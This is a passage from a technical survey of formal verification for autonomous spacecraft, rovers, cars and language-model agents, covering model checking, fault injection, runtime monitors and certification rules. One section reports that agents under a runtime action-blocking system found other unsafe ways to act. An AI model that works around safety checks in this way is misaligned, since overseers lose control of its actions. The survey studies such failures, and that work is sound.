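According to Havelund and colleagues, the 1997 check did not prevent the failure because it was meant to evaluate model checking, not to validate Remote Agent, and because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. A more thorough search of the 1997 model would therefore not have helped. Even for the code it covered, the model was more useful for finding mistakes than for ruling them out. Every mistake in the model was also in the Lisp program, but the team had simplified the program informally when building the model and might have left other mistakes out.

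The earlier work had shown people what to look for, and members of both groups noticed the new code's resemblance to the daemon when they read it in 1999. A programming rule against separating the test from the wait might have prevented the deadlock with much less work than another 12 person-weeks.

### Running the diagnosis program itself

The diagnosis program Livingstone has a general reasoning engine and a model of the particular machine. Even if the model contains enough information to diagnose a fault, the engine may have bugs, and it can miss the right explanation because engineers limit its search to keep it fast. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, Lindsey and Pecheur present a tool that runs the actual diagnosis program instead of checking only its model.

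Livingstone PathFinder connects the diagnosis program to a simulator and a script of possible commands and faults. At each step:

1. The tool takes the next event from the script and applies it to the simulator.
2. If the event is a command, the tool also passes it to the diagnosis program. It does not pass on faults.
3. The simulator produces new sensor readings, and the diagnosis program uses them to update its list of candidates, each of which is a possible set of faults.
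4. The tool compares the candidates with the faults it has injected.

It then returns to an earlier point and tries another branch of the script. For example, if a script has three commands in a fixed order, and one of three faults occurs before, between or after them, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible runs.

This approach combines testing and model checking. A mismatch comes from the real program, so it cannot be caused by an error in a separate model of that program. However, the search covers only the scenarios in the script. Lindsey and Pecheur tried the tool on Livingstone's model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. That model has about 10⁵⁵ states, and the search using their larger script covered 10,216 states in a little over three hours.

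The number of mismatches depended on how they compared the candidates with the injected faults:

| Requirement for at least one candidate | Mismatches with the larger script |
|---|---|
| It matches the injected faults exactly | 9,621 |
| It contains only injected faults | 5 |

All but 137 of the 9,621 cases were trivial. A valve that sticks shut has no visible effect until someone tries to open it, so at first no program could diagnose it. The second requirement removes these trivial cases, but it is very weak: it catches falsely reported faults but not missed ones. A diagnosis program that always reported "no faults" would pass, because an empty list contains no false reports.

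In one of the five remaining mismatches, a helium valve failed to close, and Livingstone instead reported a broken position sensor or an unknown fault. Specialists solved the problem by adjusting the model's estimates of how likely each fault was. Another mismatch, with a smaller script, exposed a bug in the function that saves and restores Livingstone's internal state. The bug was in the engine, so checking the X-34 model could not have revealed it. Livingstone PathFinder also used this function to return to earlier points, so the bug had corrupted some of its own results.

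The tool took almost three hours to find the first of the five mismatches when it followed each run to its end before trying another, but under four minutes when it explored all the short runs first.

By default, the simulator is a second copy of Livingstone with the same model. If the model describes a valve wrongly, both copies have the same error and their results agree. Lindsey and Pecheur were therefore connecting a separate simulator from NASA's Johnson Space Center. This simulator could reveal such errors but might not be able to return to earlier states.

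### A satellite with two fuel lines

Dennis and colleagues checked an agent that makes its own response to a fault. It controls a satellite that flies in formation in low Earth orbit, where a ground station can contact it for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. The satellite has thrusters along three axes, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with two fuel lines. When the pressure in a thruster's output line drops too low, the abstraction layer adds the belief that the thruster is broken. The Gwendolen agent then has four plans:

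| What the agent believes about the broken thruster | Response |
|---|---|
| It is on its first fuel line, and the agent has not fixed it before | Switch to the second line |
| It has no spare line | Abort the manoeuvre, inform the leader and switch off the thrusters |
| It is on its first line, but the agent has already fixed it once | Abort in the same way |
| The agent has already aborted | Delete the record that the thruster was fixed |

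The team had tested the agent by injecting hardware failures into a simulation and pushing physical test satellites off course. They added the last two plans only after model checking revealed cases the tests had missed, in which reports changed unusually quickly.

The check again gave the agent every combination of the chosen reports. Here the reports can change only when the agent acts, because the model treats reasoning as instantaneous. The main result about faults rests on four assumptions, here for thruster *x* and a satellite that has to take the middle position in a line:

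- Planning succeeds: whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one.
- Flying succeeds: whenever it carries out the route, it eventually believes it is in position.
- Switching succeeds: □(A(sat, change_line(x)) → ◇¬B(sat, broken(x)))
- Nothing is irreparable: □(B(sat, broken(x)) → □¬B(sat, aborted))

AJPF verified that, under these assumptions, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. The last two assumptions deserve a closer look.

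The assumption that switching succeeds holds almost automatically. After changing the valves and waiting, the abstraction layer deletes the belief that the thruster is broken before checking the pressure. It restores the belief if the pressure is still low. This brief deletion satisfies the assumption even if the second line has also ruptured.

The final assumption concerns the agent more than its surroundings, since the agent itself decides whether to abort. It excludes every run in which the agent aborts after a breakage. The result therefore shows that the agent reaches its position if it does not abort, but not that it aborts only when it should. A more direct requirement would be that the agent never aborts because of a thruster while it believes an untried spare line remains.

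Adding faults greatly increased the cost of checking:

| Faults in the model | What AJPF verified, given the assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Thruster *x* can break | The same | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any thruster can break | The agent eventually believes either this or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |

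The property in the last row holds in any run where the agent notices a broken thruster, whatever the agent does next, so checking it does not test the repair. Dennis and colleagues could not check the stronger property for all three thrusters because the extra assumptions made its automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

They also checked a leader that assigns positions to four satellites. AJPF took just over an hour to verify that, if all four respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a square and then a line. To save time, they left out thruster failures, so no satellite ever reports an abort and the leader's plan for dealing with one never runs. One of the printed safety formulas is too weak. It is meant to ensure that a satellite never has two positions at once, but it has "and" where it needs "or". It forbids a satellite on the left from being in the middle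 *and* on the right, so a satellite with both the left and middle positions would satisfy it.

### Extending a whole design with faults

A spacecraft fault often involves power, hardware and software together, so engineers also need to analyse the whole design. xSAP, a tool from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, does this by adding faults from a library to a nominal model, as its predecessor FSAP/NuSMV-SA did.

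*The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a fault library that offers more than the inverted, random and stuck values of the MCMAS compiler. For example, a value can also decline gradually, and users choose separately whether a fault is permanent or comes and goes. This answers much of Joshi and Heimdahl's criticism of the earlier tool. Unlike that tool, xSAP can handle models with infinitely many states.

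From the faulty model, xSAP generates fault trees and their probabilities. It also produces failure mode and effects tables, which start from the faults and list their consequences. Three further features address problems that a plain fault tree leaves out:

- **Order.** A special gate represents faults that are dangerous only in a particular sequence. A broken switch may matter only if it breaks before the backup comes on.
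- **Common causes.** One event, such as an engine bursting, can trigger several faults at once or in a cascade. An engineer could use this for the burst tyre that cuts both of an aircraft's brake lines.
- **Delay.** A timed failure propagation graph records how quickly the effects of a fault can spread, and in which operating modes.

These delays help set deadlines for recovery. Suppose that after a solar array fails, the battery takes at least 20 minutes to drain to a dangerous level. If the software needs up to 5 minutes to detect the fault and up to 3 to switch to a spare, it has at least 12 minutes left.

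The European Space Agency funded COMPASS, a set of tools in which engineers describe hardware, software and failures in one dialect of the architecture language AADL. COMPASS uses xSAP for some of its computation. It produces fault trees and effects tables, evaluates fault tolerance, and supports ordinary model checking and performance analysis. In 2015, users still had to write out each fault's behaviour themselves, without xSAP's library. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes a similar link between xSAP and another design tool.

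Engineers can also use a faulty model to check fault detection and recovery software. Detection requires that an alarm always follows the fault, □(fault → ◇alarm), and that no alarm sounds without a fault. Recovery requires that the spacecraft eventually returns to a safe mode and stays there. The detection formulas refer to an actual alarm, unlike the diagnosability formulas, so they test the detection software as designed. The agency funded two follow-up projects on such software, both using xSAP. In 2015, the tool's developers still planned to add diagnosability analysis to xSAP itself.

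In one of the agency's studies, engineers used COMPASS on a satellite platform while its developers were building the software conventionally. *Formal correctness, safety, dependability, and performance analysis of a satellite* reports a model with nearly 50 million states and fault trees of up to 66 nodes. COMPASS automatically generated these trees, which engineers usually draw by hand. The work revealed numerous inconsistencies in the early design documents. Finding some of these may not have required a model checker, because conflicts between documents become apparent as soon as someone tries to combine them in one model.

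The satellite's model reached the limits of what the tools could handle, although the faulty model of the submarine Autosub6000 had almost a thousand times as many reachable states. The satellite study also covered continuous quantities and probabilities, which the submarine's model did not include.

### Four tools for one rover

A radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that waits for instructions loses a great deal of time. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity a Gwendolen agent. The rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C, skips any with too much radiation, and must keep its arm and mast closed in high wind. No single tool suited the whole system, so they used four:

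| Part of the system | Tool | Example of what they checked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | AJPF | After setting off for a waypoint, the rover eventually believes it is there |
| The agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny, a language with an automatic program prover | The agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | The model checker FDR4 | Every task sent to one of them eventually brings back a result |
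| The running simulation | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | If wind and radiation are both below 5, the conditions count as "fine" |

The first property closely resembles the satellite study's assumption that a satellite flying its route eventually believes it has arrived. AJPF can verify this property for the rover only if the model of the surroundings always reports an arrival or the program adds the belief itself. If the wheels could get stuck in sand, the property would fail. The satellite study's version is easier to judge because its formula includes the assumption.

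Cardoso and colleagues also proved in Dafny that the rover is never at waypoint B when the radiation there is too high. In their model, the radiation at B decays over time, so the proof does not cover a rise in radiation after the rover arrives, when the rover would need time to leave.

The Dafny and FDR4 results concern hand-written models. The monitors help link these results to the running system by intercepting messages between components and checking them against the conditions used in the proofs. A monitor could detect that the software had classified dangerous radiation as "fine", but not that the radiation sensor was reading too low.

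Cardoso and colleagues left combining the four sets of results to future work, but several of them had already proposed a way to do it in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019). They write each component's assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic, then verify each component by whatever method suits it. Applying this to the rover would show that the agent needs more than the message check guarantees. The agent needs an eventual report that it has arrived, but the message check guarantees only an eventual result, which could be that the move failed.

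### Satellites that repair one another

*Model-based dependability and performance analysis for satellite systems with collaborative maintenance maneuvers* (Baouya, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) uses stochastic games and the model checker PRISM-games to analyse the reliability of satellites. A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process by dividing the choices among several players. PRISM-games can calculate what some players can guarantee whatever the others do, much as in ATL but with probabilities.

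An example with invented numbers shows why the division matters. A satellite with a fault can restart itself, which works with probability 0.70, or wait for a repair satellite, which succeeds with probability 0.95. If the repair satellite does not come, the battery runs down, and a restart then works with probability 0.50.

- If one operator controls both satellites, the faulty one should wait, and the probability of recovery is 0.95.
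- If the repair satellite may have other priorities, waiting guarantees only 0.50, so the faulty satellite should restart itself at once for a guaranteed 0.70.

In a Markov decision process where one operator controls both satellites' choices, the best plan would be to wait in either case. An engineer therefore has to decide who controls each choice before using the checker to find the best plan. Treating the repair satellite as an opponent is cautious, since it may well intend to help. A reliable estimate of how often it comes could change the answer again. With these numbers, waiting is better if it comes more than 44 per cent of the time.

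## From a verified model to a working vehicle

The satellite's best plan in the last example depended on how often a repair satellite comes, which no model checker can determine. Every proof about a vehicle relies on facts like this. In the chain Dennis describes, sensors produce data, software turns the data into beliefs, the agent chooses an action, a control system executes the command, and something happens in the real world.

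AJPF checks the agent's choice of action. In Dennis's example, a robot stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. AJPF tries all four combinations of these beliefs, including an obstacle on a path, where both rules apply. Dennis reports that mistakes in handling several events at once are typical of what the method finds.

As with the aircraft's radar, the other links need separate evidence. To prove that a search robot actually reaches a person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors detect people and its motors work, because a robot with a failed motor can decide correctly and still not move.

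### Continuous motion in discrete steps

Suppose the software reports an obstacle as "far" beyond 25 metres, "near" between 5 and 25 metres, and "too close" below that. In the model, the distance always passes through "near", so a model checker can prove that the agent gets a warning before the obstacle is too close. But if the vehicle approaches at 30 metres a second and the sensor reports once a second, the vehicle can be "far" at 26 metres in one reading and hit the obstacle before the next, a case that the model doesn't include.

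The remedy is to show that the model includes every step the vehicle can take. Ten readings a second would be enough here, because the vehicle then covers only 3 metres between readings and cannot skip a band 20 metres wide. The warning would still come too late, since braking from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. Control engineers have to calculate this braking distance with equations of motion. If they are unsure whether a step is possible, they should include it in the model, because leaving out a possible step may produce a false proof, while including an impossible one may produce a false counterexample.

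The submarine's discrete model depended on the same kind of reduction. Some researchers avoid this, and the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) mentions a way to model discrete and continuous behaviour together.

### One model for the proof and the monitor

The safest model of an agent's surroundings allows every combination of beliefs, but it can be too large to check. Engineers then exclude combinations that they think will never occur, and the proof depends on that assumption. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use the same description of the surroundings first to check the agent and then to watch for violations of that description while the agent runs.

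The engineer lists the beliefs that can arrive and the actions the agent can take, then adds constraints of three kinds:

- *When*: the agent has one belief only while it has (or lacks) another.
- *Before*: one belief must arrive before another can.
- *Cause*: a particular action always produces a particular belief.

A compiler turns this list into a trace expression, a formula that describes the permitted sequences of events. A second program converts the trace expression into the Java model that AJPF needs. The runtime monitor uses the trace expression directly. It receives each change in the agent's perceptions and each action, and moves the formula to its next state. If the formula has no next state for an event, the monitor reports a violation.

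| | Cruise control | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that can arrive | 4 | 8 |
| AJPF without constraints | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | Ran out of memory |
| AJPF with constraints | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 10,438 states, 51 s |
| Monitor's average time per event | 0.5 ms | 0.68 ms |

One constraint for the cruise control was that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The original program enforced this by refusing to accelerate in unsafe conditions. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that it no longer overrode the driver. With the constraints, AJPF still proved that the car keeps returning to a state where it believes it is safe or is braking. Without them, the property is false, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, a driver could crash the car this way, and the monitor reported the violation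 when the driver accelerated unsafely.

A second constraint looks wrong. It requires the driver to accelerate before the car reaches the speed limit, but the cruise control accelerates to that limit by itself and may well reach it before the driver touches the pedal. AJPF never examined such runs. The monitor would report a violation the first time one occurred, so a short test drive with the monitor on would expose the mistake.

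One constraint for the rover was that the command to open the mast always produces the belief that the mast is open. Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail in simulation. The monitor reported nothing until the rover's next action, a turn of the wheels, because a missing belief is not an event. If the next action is dangerous with the mast in the wrong position, this warning comes too late. Adding a time limit to each *cause* constraint would let the monitor warn sooner.

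### What a monitor can miss, and what follows an alarm

A monitor that receives the same perceptions as the agent, as the Curiosity rover's monitors do, cannot detect a wrong sensor reading. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) notes that monitoring with LTL usually assumes that the system supplies all the necessary information, but a faulty sensor may not supply it. The best remedy is a second source, such as a camera that checks the radar.

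Software between the sensor and the monitor can also distort what the monitor receives. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note that an input library may change the format of the data a component receives. Before deployment, they therefore add a separate proof that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumptions.

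An alarm means that the vehicle has left the conditions covered by the proof, though it may not be in danger. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) recommends that developers who get an alarm during testing revise the assumptions, check the agent again and repeat the test. Once the vehicle is in service, the paper suggests handing control to a person, switching to a failsafe system, or reasoning about whether the current situation is safe.

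The right response depends on the vehicle. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres if its driver needs ten seconds to take over. A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The failsafe system should also rely on fewer assumptions than the program it replaces, or the same violation may cause both to fail. Knowing which assumption has failed also helps. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that uses an automatic solver to check each change in a robot's inputs against the assumptions and list any that the change violates.

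### The software and hardware beneath the agent

Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks a Gwendolen agent's source code, but the vehicle runs bytecode on a Java virtual machine. A bug in the interpreter, the compiler, the virtual machine or the operating system could make the agent behave differently from the verified program. Timing can also differ. If the virtual machine pauses for 200 milliseconds to reclaim memory, a car at 30 metres a second travels six metres before the agent can react.

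Translating a model into code by hand adds another opportunity for error. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combines a proof in UPPAAL with a monitor for the proof's assumptions, but programmers wrote the code by hand from the model.

The strongest remedy is a refinement proof, which shows that every step of the program matches a step the model allows. The C compiler CompCert has such a proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports tests of C compilers on random programs. Every conventional compiler tested produced wrong code, but the tests found no such errors in the parts of CompCert that its proof covers. To benefit from this, an engineer would have to translate a Gwendolen agent into C, and that translation would need its own proof.

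A more recent paper, Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), covers programs that let several language-model agents share data. In one example, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old one. Khan used Verus, a proof tool for the language Rust, to prove that two methods of coordinating the agents always prevent this error and that the deployed code refines the verified models. The proofs rest on two axioms about how the code represents data, and on the assumption that the system's locks work as modelled. Khan states the axioms and the assumption openly, so an engineer knows what is left to test.

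### Faults that nobody listed

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead, and the vehicle uses the middle of the three readings. The true distance is 40 metres.

| Situation | Readings (m) | Distance the vehicle uses (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 40, 40, 40 | 40 |
| One sensor sticks at 200 | 200, 40, 40 | 40 |
| Two sensors stick at 200 | 200, 200, 40 | 200 |
| Snow covers all three | 200, 200, 200 | 200 |

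If a vehicle uses the middle reading from three sensors, and the fault list contains one fault for each sensor with only one occurring at a time, a model checker will prove that the vehicle tolerates every fault on the list. The proof holds however the faulty sensor behaves, because the middle reading always equals a correct reading or lies between two correct ones. It does not cover two simultaneous sensor faults or snow, either of which can make the vehicle drive into the car ahead.

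A search for cut sets finds dangerous combinations of listed faults. To cover unforeseen failure modes, the engineer can let a faulty component produce any output. This still doesn't account for common causes, such as the snow or a burst tyre that cuts both of an aircraft's brake lines. Engineers have to find these by looking for what the components share, such as a power supply, a location, a piece of software or the weather. Using different kinds of sensor reduces the risk, because snow that blocks a camera may not block a radar.

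### Injecting faults into simulators and hardware

Engineers can also look for missing faults by disturbing something closer to the real vehicle.

| Where they inject faults | What they can cover | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Every timing and combination the model allows | Anything the model leaves out |
| A simulator running the vehicle's software | The runs they choose, with approximate physics | Errors in the simulated sensors and physics |
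| The hardware | Real processors, devices and delays | Rare combinations, and faults they cannot trigger safely |

The choice of simulator runs matters a great deal. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Their tool, DriveFI, uses a probabilistic model of the car to predict which corrupted values would be dangerous and when. It found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while random injection found none in several weeks.

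Dangerous faults may be too rare for random injection to find. If one in 10,000 possible injections is dangerous, a thousand random ones have about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. A guided search is much better at finding problems, but it cannot show that none remain, because its predictions may be wrong. Model checking can show that none remain for the modelled faults, so the two methods work well together. An engineer can replay a counterexample from the model in the simulator to see whether it is real, and add any new failure found in the simulator to the model.

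### When a neural network supplies the beliefs

If an agent relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians ahead, AJPF can treat the network like the aircraft's unreliable radar and check only the agent's decisions under both possible outputs. Proving the network correct is much harder, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Specialised tools can prove narrower facts, for example that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's output.

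*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts with a formal model of the conventional components and automatically calculates the weakest assumption about the neural network's outputs under which the whole system satisfies a given property. The weakest assumption rules out no more behaviour than necessary. For example, a vehicle might remain safe after one wrong output but not after three in a row.

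Engineers can use this assumption to train and test the network, or turn it into a runtime monitor. The monitor can only check what it observes, so it can detect three contradictory answers in a row but needs another source of information to detect that three consistent answers are wrong. Detecting an error prevents an accident only if the vehicle has time to respond.

### When a language model chooses the actions

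Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, model check the choices of a language model directly. For each state, their tool describes the situation in a prompt, reads the language model's answer as an action and adds the states that can follow, so it explores only states that the language model's choices can reach. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of an unwanted event.

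In one test, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it. It moves in the chosen direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four small language models fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but its choices reached only four states, too few to get to the goal. The four states and ten transitions match an agent that answers "up" every time and slides back and forth along the top edge. The property required the agent only to stay out of the water, not to reach the goal.

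Current models are far more capable, so these probabilities don't indicate how they would perform. The method's limits still apply. It requires a fixed random seed and a choice that depends only on the current state. It also queries the language model in every reachable state, which took one reasoning model over four hours for 17 states. Changing the prompt or the model version requires a new check.

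Another approach lets the language model answer anything and verifies the program around it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one on AgentVerify, a system that checks LTL properties this way. Another system, AgentProof, examines the graph of steps that a team of agents can follow. Of 18 such graphs, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. These checks finish in under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but they do not cover plans that agents invent while running.

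The review's classification has no category for logics of belief or intention. A language model doesn't store a list of beliefs as a BDI agent does, so an engineer who wants to check its beliefs has to build a program around it that keeps such a list.

Someone also has to write the properties. In one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had valid syntax, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models probably do better, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning remains dangerous because the checker will accept it.

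### Blocking actions at run time

Many systems for language-model agents check each action just before it happens. These checks enforce rules but do not prove in advance that the agent will behave well. Agent-C, for example, checks rules about the order of actions while the model is writing its next command, and steers the model towards a compliant one. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent in tests. ProbGuard instead predicts violations, and in driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms.

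Preventing bad actions may still leave the agent unable to do its job. In another study they review, a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe ways to act. The result comes from customer-service tasks and needs replication. The problem could be worse on the road, because a car is left standing in a traffic lane if every move it proposes is blocked.

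### Faults in teams of language models

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into teams of language-model agents by dropping, delaying and damaging their messages, then measured whether the teams still completed their tasks. In over 29,000 runs, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2 per cent of the runs where this happened failed. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share rose to 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked normal.

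Teams with a flat structure completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3 per cent for teams that worked in sequence. The flat teams did better mainly when the evidence could reach an agent by another path. Recovery failed when the same fault affected every path, as with snow on three sensors.

A larger model may not make an agent more tolerant of faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), faults in the agents' tools reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters was no more tolerant than one with 20 billion, and the surrounding software mattered more than model size. If the hardware is damaged, repeating a question may not help either, because the same damage can affect every answer. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates such damage by flipping two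 bits in one of a model's weights and leaving them flipped for the whole task.

By contrast, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams of language-model agents withstood Byzantine members better than teams of traditional agents. These results may be compatible, because a language model can check a suspicious message but cannot read one that never arrived. All of these studies are tests, and none involves controlling a vehicle.

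### What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It sets up to 71 objectives, depending on how serious a failure would be. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the results, test the program and measure how much of the code the tests cover.

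The DO-333 supplement allows formal analysis to replace some of the reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developers must justify every assumption. If they analyse the source code, they also need evidence that the compiler preserves the property. They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

An AJPF proof would therefore need support at several of the links described above, including the model of the surroundings and the virtual machine. Learned components are harder to certify under DO-178C, because no particular line of code in a neural network implements the requirement to recognise a runway. DO-178C also covers only whether software meets its requirements, and separate safety standards cover whether those requirements are right.

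Rules for automated road vehicles put more weight on the manufacturer's safety process and the vehicle's behaviour. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management and documents, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and require reports once it is in service. Simulation counts as evidence if the manufacturer can show it is credible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator collects crash reports. None of these rules requires a formal proof, though a manufacturer can include one in its safety argument. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, includes formal verification and fault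 injection among its methods.

Some regulators have shown interest in designs that are easier to verify. Luckcuck and colleagues cite principles, written with representatives of Britain's nuclear regulator, under which autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". A BDI agent with readable plans fits this description better than a neural network.

### How large a role for proof?

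In *Assurance of Agent Systems* (2010), Winikoff asked what would justify confidence in an agent once it is deployed, and concluded that research on formal verification was too narrowly focused to provide that confidence alone. Most of the weak links above support that conclusion. Proof can also take effort that would do more good elsewhere. Suppose perception errors cause one accident every 10,000 hours and decision errors cause one every million hours. Eliminating every decision error would then prevent about 1 per cent of accidents.

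Proof is most useful where tests are unlikely to find the problem. Aviation safety engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A proof can rule out whole classes of mistake, such as the deadlock that ground tests of Remote Agent missed, although it does not provide a failure rate.

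Such mistakes tend to lie in small programs that coordinate other components, handle faults or hand over control. These programs are a good place to start formal verification because they are small enough to model check and ordinary tests rarely run them. AI systems that write proofs may make it practical to extend verification to compilers and operating systems, but cameras will still need to be tested in conditions such as snow.
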